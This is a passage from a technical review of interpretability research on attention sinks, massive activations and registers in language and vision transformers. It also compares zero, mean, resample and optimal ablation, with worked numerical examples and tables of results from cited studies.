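Such an update is sizeable, and removing it changes the model's later vectors, so it is not a no-op. But it carries hardly any information about the image, since a different image produces nearly the same vector. Fesser and colleagues still call it a "broadcast", with a caveat, but readers may take the word to mean that a message is being sent.

"Constant update" is a better name for an update that the model depends on but that can be replaced by its average over many inputs. A head with such an update adds a fixed vector that later layers need, so it is neither dormant nor passing information about the scene to the patches. As with the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B, replacing the vector with zero has a large effect, while replacing it with its average has a small one. Only the comparison with the average, or with another image, shows whether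 information specific to the image passed through the sink.

In a language model, the BOS token's value vectors are constant because the token can't attend to the text that follows it. Even a large one can't carry information about that text to later tokens. The same reasoning helps explain why Qwen3 8B did much worse on MMLU when Fu and colleagues zeroed the first token's value vector in every head. The first token can't have held any information about the question beyond its own identity, so most of the loss must come from removing a vector that the model relied on, not from removing information about the question.

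The evidence for constant updates in image models is less certain. The change Fesser and colleagues found was much smaller but not zero, and a small image-specific part could matter to a classifier. They measured distances between patch vectors, not the accuracy of any task that uses them. Their swaps also exchanged only value vectors, while each image kept its own attention weights, which can carry information too.

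### A constant vector as a tag

In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) propose that many sinks mark groups of tokens through a mechanism they call "catch, tag, and release". A group of tokens attends to the sink (catch), the head adds the same vector to each of them (tag), and they continue through the residual stream (release), where later layers can use that vector to distinguish them from other tokens.

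Their example is a model that must average only the numbers after a separator, whose position varies. Each number *x* starts as the pair (*x*, −1), and the separator as (0, −*s*), where *s* is large. The first layer's attention score is the dot product of two tokens' vectors, which is *s* between a later number and the separator but only *xy* + 1 between two numbers *x* and *y*. Numbers after the separator therefore attend almost entirely to it. Adding the separator's value vector, (0, *s*), turns them into roughly (*x*, *s* − 1), while earlier numbers become (*x*, 0). The second layer attends equally to every token with a large second entry and averages their first entries. For the sequence 0.7, 0.2, separator, 0.4, 0.6, it returns 0.5.

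The separator's value vector is identical in every sequence, so replacing it with the one from another sequence would change nothing. The sink therefore supplies a constant update by the swap test, but the model can't solve the task without the sink because the answer depends on which tokens receive the tag. To tell a tag from a truly constant update, a researcher would also have to exchange the attention weights, for instance by giving each token its average weight on the sink. Fesser and colleagues removed attention to their sinks but didn't exchange attention weights between images, so some of their constant vectors could be tags.

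Zhang and colleagues state in their abstract that averaging makes the mechanism necessary, but their theorem proves only that the mechanism works for one particular choice of weights. In *Attention Sinks*, the version they presented at NeurIPS later that year, they make the weaker claim that a model can solve a minimal problem this way and that the mechanism emerges when they train a model.

The evidence from a real model is partly descriptive. In one early head of Phi-3 Medium, a language model from Microsoft, later tokens attend to one of two sinks, and the head's outputs cluster by which sink a token attended to. Similar clusters are still visible in layer 17. This suggests the tags last, though it doesn't show that anything in layer 17 uses them.

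Zhang and colleagues intervened by pruning Phi-3 Medium, removing half its weights with each of three methods. Only one method, OATS, explicitly keeps the simple low-rank structure that they believe produces sinks. The models pruned with the other two, Wanda and SparseGPT, lost some of their sinks. All three pruned models did about equally well on MMLU questions without worked examples. As the number of examples rose to five, the OATS model did better than the other two, and the SparseGPT model didn't improve. Losing tags that separate one example from the next would explain this, but so would many other kinds of damage, since removing half the weights changes far more than the sinks.

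The NeurIPS version adds probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. The probes could read meaningful properties from the tags, including whether a statement is true. This is better evidence that some sinks normally carry information, because the researchers didn't alter the model to put it there. But a probe can find information that the model never uses. Zhang and colleagues also limit the claim to sinks later in the text, such as punctuation marks, and suspect that the first token serves as a fixed bias or a way to switch heads off.

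Unlike the BOS token, later sinks can attend to the text before them. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues found weaker sinks in the middle layers of language models that behave differently from the BOS token. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes a classifier that detects false statements from how strongly tokens act as sinks. The classifier receives only attention maps, yet it relies most on sinks with large value vectors. This is a correlation, but such sinks probably do something that depends on the text.

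### High-norm patches and registers

The idea that sinks store information became well known through image models. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) reported in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that about 2% of the patch tokens in DINOv2 giant had final vectors roughly ten times longer than the rest. These tokens were mostly on plain background, where a patch looks like its neighbours and overwriting it loses little information. The long vectors appeared only in the three largest of the six model sizes, and only after a third of training.

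Darcet and colleagues trained probes on single tokens to find out what these patches held. High-norm patches held less local detail than normal ones but more information about the whole image. A probe could predict a normal patch's position 41.7% of the time, but a high-norm patch's only 22.8%. From one randomly chosen patch, a probe identified the type of aircraft in a photograph with 79.1% accuracy if the patch had a high norm, and 17.1% if it was normal. On ImageNet, a standard collection of images in everyday categories, the gap was much smaller, at 69.0% against 65.8%.

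They concluded that large models reuse redundant patches to store, process and retrieve global information. To provide another place for this, they trained new models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. The high-norm patches disappeared, and performance stayed the same or improved slightly on most tests.

The probes show that these tokens hold information about the image in the unedited model, but not that other tokens retrieve it. The register experiment doesn't settle that either, because registers might serve only to absorb attention. Fesser and colleagues found that registers in DINOv2 giant take over most of the attention that sinks had received, and that most of these register sinks look like no-ops. The results of Darcet's probes and Fesser's swaps are compatible, even where they concern the same tokens, because a value vector is a projection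 of a token's full vector and may leave out the part that depends on the image.

Other work confirms that the high-norm tokens respond to the whole image. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) compared the overlapping region of two crops of the same picture, shifted by one patch. In one CLIP model, the attention on ordinary patches moved by an average of 2.5 patch widths between the crops, and the attention on high-norm patches moved by 5.4. The pixels in a patch therefore don't determine whether it becomes one of these tokens. The experiment doesn't show what information the tokens pass on.

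A simpler account is that registers mainly hold large activations. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the high norms to a small set of neurons and moved those neurons' activity into an extra, untrained token. In an appendix, they also approximated the combined update from four trained registers with a single constructed token. The two updates had a cosine similarity of 0.834, where 1 would mean the same direction. They take this as a sign that the simpler account is right, but the match is loose. At that similarity, the part of the original update that the single token fails to reproduce is still about 55% as long as the whole.

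Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, trained separate sparse autoencoders on registers and on high-norm patches in layer 8 of DINOv2's small version. They then switched off the five most active features for each image. This lowered the similarity between the model's original and altered representations by 48.17% for registers and 0.31% for high-norm patches. They conclude that register features matter about 150 times as much, and describe those features as high-level concepts.

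Their own control experiment undermines the claim that register features represent concepts in the image. Switching off the five least active features lowered the similarity by 47.05%, almost as much as switching off the top five. If the claim were right, the strongest features should matter far more than the weakest. Part of the drop may come from the autoencoder, whose reconstructions of register tokens had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 to the originals. After a large disruption, the same five features also dominated regardless of the image. Varma and colleagues suggest that registers stabilise the model, in which case much of the registers' effect would be another constant update.

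One of their results doesn't fit with registers acting only as constants. Replacing one of the four registers with an average had almost no effect, but replacing a second caused an abrupt loss of similarity. An average over images should be a good substitute for something constant, although an average over different tokens might not be. The figure for high-norm patches is even harder to use, because Darcet and colleagues found no such outliers in the small version of DINOv2. The patches that Varma and colleagues selected, the top 2.37% by norm, may just have been the ordinary patches with the highest norms.

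### Making the BOS token carry information

The BOS token in a language model normally holds no information about the text. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) changed this without retraining. While the model processes the prompt, they let the BOS token attend to the whole prompt in one chosen layer. Every other token still attends only to earlier tokens. The BOS token's new vector then passes through the remaining layers, where later tokens can attend to it.

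To check what information the BOS token had picked up, they took 500 prompts and tried to match each prompt's altered BOS vector to the average of its other tokens' vectors. The match was correct for up to 68% of prompts in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and up to 97% in Qwen3-VL 8B, two models that handle both images and text, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. The unaltered BOS vector was nearly identical for every prompt.

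The models also seemed to benefit. Llama 3.1 8B's average score on four text benchmarks was 60.86 with the method, 56.20 with the same step-by-step prompting alone, and 57.26 with the best rival technique. Zhu and colleagues chose the layer separately for each model and benchmark, using a tenth of the questions, which they left out of the final test. They note that on video and audio-visual questions, an earlier method, OutRo, gained little from lifting the same restriction.

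This experiment shows that a sink can be made to carry information. The BOS token cannot do so in an unmodified model because it cannot attend to later tokens. The altered token also became less of a sink. Its share of attention fell by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL 8B, which suggests that the original, unchanging vector partly explains why the token attracted so much attention in that model. The share fell by only 2 points in Llama 3.1 8B, although Llama's scores improved more.

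## Massive activations as fixed parameters

The BOS token's unaltered vector is nearly the same for every prompt, and in many models a few massive activations make up most of its length. They work like the 100 in y = 2x + 100, which holds no information about x, although anything built for values around 100 will fail without it. Such a constant is called a bias, and it is one of the parameters a network learns in training.

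Sun, Chen and colleagues argue that massive activations are biases of this kind, kept in the residual stream instead of among the model's weights. LLaMA2-13B has two, both at the first token. The larger averages −1,277.5 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 14.6, or about 1% of its size. Setting both to zero in layer 4, where they first appear, raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729 and cut average accuracy on five sets of questions from 71.94% to 37.50%. Setting them to their averages left perplexity at 4.88 and accuracy at 71.92%, and had a similarly small effect in the smaller LLaMA2-7B.

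Sun, Chen and colleagues found something similar in image models with registers. In DINOv2 giant, the massive activations sit in just one of the four registers. When they replaced all four registers after every layer with averages over 10,000 images, accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 87.0%. In the three smaller versions, it changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. So, at least for recognising everyday objects, these registers don't have to hold anything about the image. Varma and colleagues saw the small version's representations change abruptly when they averaged two registers, but representations can change a lot without changing the model's answer.

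### Which models can lose them

Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed massive activations in only a few models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on many more and found that the damage varies enormously. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for some of these models.

| Model | Unaltered | Massive activations set to zero |
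|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 101.73 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Gemma 7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ |

Setting the values to their averages barely changed perplexity in any model, which supports the claim that they are constants. But zeroing them harmed only some models, so they aren't always indispensable. Owen and colleagues couldn't find a clear indicator of which models zeroing would harm, and the table shows that a model's family is a poor guide. They did find a weak pattern: zeroing tends to do more harm if the values rise steeply in the early layers, stay flat and then fall steeply. Gemma 7B is an exception, because its largest values come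 in the last layer.

A harmless result is also less conclusive because Owen and colleagues changed the values at only one layer. In Falcon-2-11B the massive activations grow in several steps, so later layers may restore much of what they removed. Owen and colleagues also found GPT-2 almost unaffected. But when Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, held GPT-2's three most extreme dimensions at zero or at their layer's median throughout the network, the prediction loss rose from 3.8 to 8.3. Doing the same to random dimensions raised the loss by at most 0.18. Li's method probably overstates the damage from removing massive activations, since it also erased the values of ordinary tokens in those three dimensions.

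### How they rise and fall

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations through the network block by block. LLaMA2-7B has 64 blocks, alternating between attention and feed-forward. At block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer, the first token's vector gains its massive activations. They stay in the residual stream because the middle blocks add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller in those dimensions. Block 62, also a feed-forward block, cancels them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

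Other models show the same pattern. In Qwen3 8B, block 14 of 72 writes the massive values and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them. The cancellation presumably helps because the last vector at each position is used to predict the next token, and the final normalisation would otherwise leave little besides the massive values.

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise traced the jump to one early layer in each model they examined. Their main example, Qwen3 4B, has no BOS token, so the word in the first position varies with the input. After the seventh layer, the vector at that position still points in almost the same direction for every input. A fixed starting token can't explain this, so the network must be replacing the word's vector with a constant.

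### The quadratic amplifier

To explain how one block can produce such a jump, Sun, Canziani and colleagues looked at the arithmetic of the feed-forward block. In Llama and similar models, it computes

$$F(h) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot W_{\text{up}}h\right)$$

where *h* is the normalised vector, the three *W*'s are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. If it leaves its input almost unchanged, the block multiplies one weighted sum of *h* by another. Each dimension *k* of the output is then a quadratic function of the input:

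$$F(h)_k \approx h^\top S_k h$$

Here $S_k$ is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the block's weights. Such a matrix has special directions, its eigenvectors, along which it only stretches a vector, and the amount of stretching is the eigenvalue. In the dimensions that hold massive activations, a single eigenvalue λ is far larger than all the others. If *s* is its eigenvector, scaled to length one, and θ is the angle between *s* and *h*, then

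$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda\,(s \cdot h)^2 = \lambda D \cos^2\theta$$

The last step follows because normalisation gives *h* a length of √*D*, where *D* is the number of dimensions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues mistakenly omit the square, printing this step as λ√*D* cos θ.

The square makes the amplifier selective. LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so a token whose vector has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with *s* gets an output of 1,024λ, while one with a similarity of 0.05 gets about 10λ, a hundred times less. The printed formula would give 32λ and 3.2λ, only a tenfold difference.

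The affected dimensions also share nearly the same eigenvector. A token that lines up with that eigenvector therefore triggers all of them at once, and the ratios between their values depend on the eigenvalues, which are the same for every token. This explains why massive activations appear together, in fixed proportions and at very few tokens.

A network can produce massive activations without this amplifier. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each. The standard version's largest activation was 3,818. A version with linear feed-forward blocks still reached 688, and one with no feed-forward blocks reached 637 by adding up smaller contributions over many layers.

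### An objection and a rival account

The derivation depends on SiLU leaving its input almost unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, checked this for the first token in six models by comparing the vectors before and after SiLU. In LLaMA2-7B, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97, and the output was 0.81 times as long as the input. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.16. Mao and colleagues conclude that the assumption roughly holds only in LLaMA2-7B, though the figures for a DeepSeek model were close, at 0.92 and 0.77.

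They propose that a single dimension of the block's input triggers the massive activations. In Llama 3.2 1B it is dimension 894, where the first token had a value of 8.8 in one example while its other entries were all below 2. To test this, they moved the largest entry of random vectors into dimension 894 and fed the vectors to the block, and massive activations appeared. When they moved the largest entry into dimension 0 or 1742 instead, none appeared.

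Their explanation allows for SiLU's two-sided behaviour. When the value *x* in the triggering dimension is large, SiLU lets some of the block's hidden units through and shuts off the rest, depending on the sign of each unit's gate weight. The output then approaches

$$F(h) \approx x^2 \sum_j \alpha_j \omega_j$$

where $\omega_j$ is the direction that hidden unit *j* writes to, and $\alpha_j$ is its strength, which is zero for the units that SiLU shuts off. In Llama 3.2 1B almost all the strength comes from one unit, and that unit writes mainly to the dimensions with massive activations. In the other five models, two or three units share this role. The formula is exact only as *x* grows without limit, so at a value of 8.8 it is an approximation too.

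The two accounts are closer than the objection suggests, because in both the output grows with the square of the input's component along one fixed direction. They coincide if the leading eigenvector lies almost entirely along one dimension. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also presented their derivation only for LLaMA2-7B and said that other models differ in the details.

Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) partly defend the amplifier in *Mind the Spike*. They studied models that handle both images and text, in which some image tokens also develop massive activations. They kept SiLU unchanged and searched numerically for the input direction that makes the relevant block write the largest value. The result matched the eigenvector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 in every model they checked. The simplified formula can therefore give the right direction even if it gives the wrong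 output size. However, that direction and its opposite have the same squared cosine, so the formula gives the same result for both, while the real block responds to only one. Most of these blocks also lie deeper in the network than the ones that act on the first text token, so the test doesn't directly answer Mao and colleagues.

### Why the first token triggers it

Almost any token has massive activations when it comes first in a text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each of LLaMA2-7B's 32,000 possible tokens in the first position and found massive activations for 31,887 of them. In the other six models they tested, the share was at least 98%. The same tokens rarely had massive activations later in a text.

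Unlike later tokens, the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weights are all 1. An attention block therefore applies the same linear operation to it in every text, which pushes its vector towards the triggering direction. Full stops and line breaks get a similar push because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that averaging shortens the attention output vector, because later tokens mix many value vectors that partly cancel, while the first token keeps its own intact. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, without a BOS token, the attention output had an average length of 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 at position 64. The feed-forward blocks that follow can detect and amplify this modest difference.

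A sink at the first position may depend on the BOS token in one model and on the position in another. When Peng and colleagues removed the BOS token from Llama 3.1 8B, the share of sink heads from the third layer onwards hardly changed, from 95.39% to 95.35%. In Mistral 7B, the share across all layers fell from 87.45% to 1.87%. They attribute this drop to training with a sliding window, in which later tokens can no longer attend to the start of the text, but that explanation remains untested.

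### How normalisation turns a huge value into a constant

Attention heads receive the massive values only after normalisation. For example, a vector with 4,096 dimensions might hold LLaMA2-7B's average massive activations, 2,557 and −1,507, in two dimensions and values of about 0.5 in the rest. Normalisation rescales the vector's length from roughly 2,968 to 64. The two large entries become about 55 and −32, and the others shrink to about 0.01. Without the massive activations, the others would have become about 1. So the head receives essentially two fixed numbers and almost none of the information the vector held about the token's own word.

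A head computes the token's key from this vector, so the key is also nearly constant and can vary only along the one or two directions that the large entries control. Heads can then learn to attend to the token by default. If most of a head's queries point more towards this key than towards those of ordinary tokens, the token becomes a sink for that head. Otherwise, the head attends according to the text.

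The value vector is nearly constant for the same reason. In one example from LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the tokens with massive activations contributed almost the same update to every token, and that this update was similar across inputs, so it amounts to a bias in the attention block. When the researchers gave each head of a small GPT-2 model its own learned key and value as a bias, the model performed equally well and developed no massive activations.

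Once a massive activation dominates its vector, making it larger has almost no further effect on the head. Doubling both large values in the example would still give 55 and −32. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained one of their 7-billion-parameter models without weight decay, a standard training rule that slightly shrinks every weight at each step. The largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, while the share of sink heads fell from 46.0% to 33.8% and perplexity got slightly worse.

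### What sets their size and location

Weight decay seems to keep massive activations from growing indefinitely. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) trained small models with different amounts of weight decay and found that the activations' peak size was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the weight decay. Four times as much decay would roughly halve the peak.

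McClendon and colleagues also tested a proposed reason for the growth. On this account, a token that many others attend to receives training signals from all of them, and normalisation weakens these signals in proportion to the size of the token's vector, so a large vector is more stable during training. When they removed individual large values from a 51-million-parameter model, the strength of the training signals changed as predicted, but removing the largest value reduced the vector's total size by only about 5%. In a model this small, the effect depends on that total size, to which many dimensions contribute.

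The choice of dimension seems to be an accident of training. Three copies of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed had no dimensions in common among their top three. In the standard copy, the top three were dimensions 357, 130 and 966, and they had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000. A researcher who finds that dimension 357 is always active in this model shouldn't expect it to stand for anything, since another run would have used a different dimension for the same purpose.

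### The sink circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 produces its sink by a different route from Llama. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced it to the way the model computes attention scores. GPT-2 adds a learned constant *b*, the query bias, to every query. Leaving out a few terms that don't matter here, the score that token *i* gives token *j* is

$$s_{ij} = (W_q x_i + b)\cdot k_j = W_q x_i \cdot k_j + b \cdot k_j$$

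where $x_i$ is the vector at token *i*, $W_q$ is the head's query matrix and $k_j$ is the key of token *j*. The term $b \cdot k_j$ doesn't depend on which token is attending, so a token for which it is large attracts attention from everywhere.

It is large for the first token because of that token's position. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector. The first layer's feed-forward block turns the vector for position 1 into one with massive activations in the dimensions that the query bias and the key weights favour.

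Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each part of this circuit on 300 texts of 40 tokens, covering ordinary language, mathematics and code. Attention from tokens in the second half of each text to the first position averaged 0.563. Erasing the first token's identity, so that only its position remained, left the average almost unchanged at 0.561. Keeping the token but giving it the vector for position 2 reduced the average to 0.017. The sink in GPT-2 therefore depends almost entirely on position.

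Removing the query bias cut the attention to 0.251, so other parts of the score must also be higher for the first token. Deleting the key weights for the three massive dimensions lowered the attention to 0.367, while deleting those for three random dimensions had no effect. Many models with sinks have no query bias or no learned position vectors, so this circuit can't explain sinks in general.

### Sinks without massive activations, and the reverse

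In LLaMA2-7B, a massive activation leads to a constant key, which makes an attention sink possible. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues could change either the activation or the sink without affecting the other by changing how they trained their 7-billion-parameter model.

| Change in training | Perplexity | Sink heads | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
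| The same, but normalising only queries and keys on the way in | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function that limits each value separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Only predictions from position 1,024 onwards count | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Only predictions from position 2,048 onwards count | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

The three changes to normalisation shrank the largest activation by at least 86% but left plenty of sinks. Training only on predictions late in a text left enormous activations but almost no sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that sinks mostly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough.

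Other researchers have also separated massive activations from attention sinks. Gu and colleagues note that in the letter-copying task of Guo and colleagues, training with a simpler algorithm, SGD, instead of the usual Adam removed the massive activations but not the sink. Peng and colleagues reserved a fixed set of dimensions for the first token, which raised the share of sink heads in a 1-billion-parameter model from 54.11% to 71.27% while suppressing extreme values. Ngnawé and colleagues found that some image-and-text models formed sinks on image tokens that had no massive activations. In Molmo2-8B, image tokens with massive activations became sinks only 24% to 34% of the time.

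A trained model may still depend on massive activations for its attention sinks, even if training could have produced sinks another way. When Li held the three most extreme dimensions of Llama 3 8B at zero or at their median, average attention to the BOS token fell from 0.675 to 0.049. In GPT-2 it barely changed, from 0.547 to 0.550, and in Pythia-410m it rose from 0.640 to 0.713. Li attributes the contrast to differences in normalisation and in how the models represent position. This is only a reasonable guess, because the experiment covered just three models and eight texts.

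A difference in interventions may explain why Li's GPT-2 result seems to conflict with that of Ran-Milo and colleagues, who weakened the sink by deleting the key weights for the massive dimensions. Deleting key weights leaves the massive values in the vector, so normalisation still shrinks the other values towards zero. Removing the massive values themselves, as Li did, leaves the other values larger after normalisation, and they may hold enough information about position to sustain the sink.

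Mao and colleagues found an intermediate case in Llama 3.2 1B. Changing the first token's value in dimension 894 from 8.8 to −7.5 or lower eliminated its massive activations and reduced its average share of attention in the next layer from 0.89 to about 0.46. The second figure may overstate how much of the sink survived, because the average includes the first token, which can attend only to itself, and the next few tokens, which have few others to attend to. If every token in a ten-token sentence spread its attention evenly, the first token's average share would still be 0.29.

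Massive activations and sinks are therefore not reliable signs of each other, and large values may remain even when both are absent. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI with a built-in alternative to sinks, has neither massive activations nor sinks on real tokens. The model still has a dimension whose values are unusually large on most tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues define massive activations as occurring at only a few tokens, so this is a different phenomenon.

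Massive activations may also do more than create sinks. In GPT-2 and Pythia, Li's intervention left the sinks in place but made the models' predictions far worse.

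## What replaces a component when it is removed

A researcher who ablates part of a network always replaces its output with some value, even if that value is zero. In LLaMA2-7B, setting the massive activations to zero broke the model, while setting them to their average left it working as before. The choice of replacement also matters for attention heads and feed-forward blocks, but the effect is less conspicuous because the constant part of their output is seldom thousands of times larger than the values around it.

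### The average and the variation around it

Let $a(x)$ be the vector that a component adds to the residual stream on input *x*, and let $\mu$ be its average over a reference set of inputs. The output then splits into two parts:

$$a(x) = \mu + \big(a(x) - \mu\big)$$

An activation's average is the same for every input, so anything that depends on the input is in the variation around that average. For the larger massive activation in LLaMA2-13B, the average is −1,277.5 and the variation is typically about 15.

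Zero ablation removes both the constant part of a component's output and its variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) explain in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* that, because components only add to the residual stream, setting one to zero is the same as deleting it, while setting it to its average replaces it with a fixed bias. They used both methods to cut GPT-2 Small down to the parts it needs for a single task, and when they pruned a head by mean ablation, its constant stayed in the network. A model that does well after mean ablation can do without the component's variation, but it may still need the constant.

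Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on another input, $x'$, chosen at random. Counterfactual ablation uses a matched input that differs only in the detail under study, such as the same sentence with other names. Optimal ablation uses the constant that harms the model's performance least, which researchers find by numerical search.

| Ablation | Average | Variation | Question |
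|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | removed | removed | How well does the model do if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | kept | removed | Does the model need what changes from input to input? |
| Resample | kept | swapped for another input's | Does the answer survive if the component responds to the wrong input? |
| Counterfactual | kept | swapped only where the matched inputs differ | Does this particular detail pass through the component? |
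| Optimal | replaced by the best constant | removed | How well could the model do without any information from the component? |

If later layers responded to the component in simple proportion, the average squared change in its output would be a fair measure of the damage. With $\sigma^2$ for the average squared length of the variation, the first three methods change the output by

$$\text{zero: } \lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \sigma^2, \qquad \text{mean: } \sigma^2, \qquad \text{resample: } 2\sigma^2$$

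Resampling doubles the variance term because it removes the correct variation and adds incorrect variation. For the activation in LLaMA2-13B, the squared mean is more than 7,000 times the variance, so zero ablation almost entirely tests the effect of removing the constant. But later layers don't respond in proportion to the size of the change, and two small examples show how much this matters.

### A constant that looks essential

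Suppose a component always outputs 10. The rest of the network contributes +3 when the right answer is yes and −3 when it is no, and a later step outputs yes if the total exceeds 10. With the component in place, the totals are 13 and 7, so every answer is right.

Zero ablation changes the totals to 3 and −3. The later step then always answers no, so if the correct answer is yes for half the questions, accuracy falls from 100% to chance, 50%. Mean ablation and resampling both replace 10 with 10, which changes nothing. The component therefore looks essential under zero ablation but irrelevant under the other two methods.

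Both results are correct. The model fails without the component, even though the component doesn't help it tell yes from no. The zero ablation doesn't show that the component computes the answer, because an engineer could delete the component, lower the later threshold from 10 to 0 and have a network that behaves identically.

### An average that the model never produces

If a head outputs 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest, its average output is 1, a value it never produces. Mean ablation therefore adds a signal on the 90% of inputs where the head output 0.

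Under mean ablation, a later step that responds to any output above 0.5 responds to every input and is wrong on 90% of them. Under zero ablation, it is wrong only on the 10% where the head was active. Under resampling, it is wrong whenever the borrowed output differs from the right one, which happens on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, of inputs. Optimal ablation uses the best constant, which here is any value up to 0.5, so it is wrong on 10% of inputs, the same as zero ablation. Mean ablation produces a smaller squared change (9) than zero ablation (10) or resampling (18), yet it does by far the most harm here. If the later step's threshold were 5, mean ablation would do no more harm than zero ablation.

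The average is the safer replacement for a component that is always on, and zero is safer for one that is usually off. Many heads are somewhere in between, and a researcher may not know in advance which kind a head is.

The choice of reference set can also mislead. Guo and colleagues' head in Llama 2 7B is active on code and nearly dormant on Wikipedia. A researcher who replaced its output with an average over both kinds of text, then tested only on Wikipedia, would add part of the code signal to every article and might wrongly conclude that the head matters there. A narrow reference set can cause the opposite error. If a component signals that a name comes next, and every sentence in the reference set ends with a name, the signal is constant within that set. Mean ablation then preserves the signal, and the component looks irrelevant, even though in ordinary text it would be highly specific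 to such sentences.

Token position matters for the same reason. If a feed-forward block writes 2,557 into one dimension at the first of 21 tokens and 0.2 at the others, its average over all positions is about 122, which is far from the true value at every token. Researchers can avoid this by computing a separate average for each position.

### Looking for the best constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed optimal ablation to avoid these choices. They ask how well a model could have done on a task without a given component, and they distinguish two ways a replacement can make the model do worse. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers use. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or enters a state that never occurred in training. The average of 1 in the second example is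 a case of spoofing. They argue that only the damage from deletion reflects the component's importance.

Among all replacements that contain no information about the input, the best constant gives the lowest expected loss. A random replacement, such as the component's output on an unrelated input, is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is an average of the losses those constants would give. That average can't be lower than the loss from the best constant.

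Li and Janson measured the difference in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model has to work out that a sentence where Mary and John go to a shop and Mary hands over an apple should end with "John". For the median head or feed-forward block, the damage under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the damage under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. Optimal ablation ranked the components in nearly the same order as counterfactual ablation (a rank correlation of 0.907), while zero ablation matched the counterfactual ranking much less closely (0.590).

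The replacement also affected how good a known circuit looked. Earlier researchers had worked out a circuit for this task by hand. When Li and Janson ablated everything outside the circuit with one of the older methods, they found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% less error than the hand-built one. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error. They count this in favour of optimal ablation, since the hand-built circuit rests on a detailed understanding of the model.

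Optimal ablation measures how much information passes through a component, but not whether the model relies on the component's constant value. In the first example above, it would assign the constant component no importance, and Li and Janson's definitions would count all the damage from zeroing as spoofing, even though the model has lost a number it relies on. The massive activations of LLaMA2-7B would also come out as unimportant, because the best constant can't do worse than the average. To learn whether the model needs a component's constant, a researcher still has to try replacing the component with zero.

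### A small effect that depends on the replacement

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, report a finding that holds under one kind of ablation but not under two others. They tested whether models copy rare words by a different mechanism from common ones. Each prompt had five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the sixth. All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, except in a control condition that mixed the bands.

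Bayat Makou and colleagues used an algorithm called ACDC to look for circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. ACDC cuts the connections between components one at a time and restores any whose removal noticeably changes the output. A cut connection carries the value it would have on a second prompt, in which new random words replace the repeated ones. They call this resampling, although the second prompt is matched to the first, as in counterfactual ablation.

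The circuits varied from run to run as well as with word frequency, so the differences between frequency bands may not reflect separate mechanisms. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6%.

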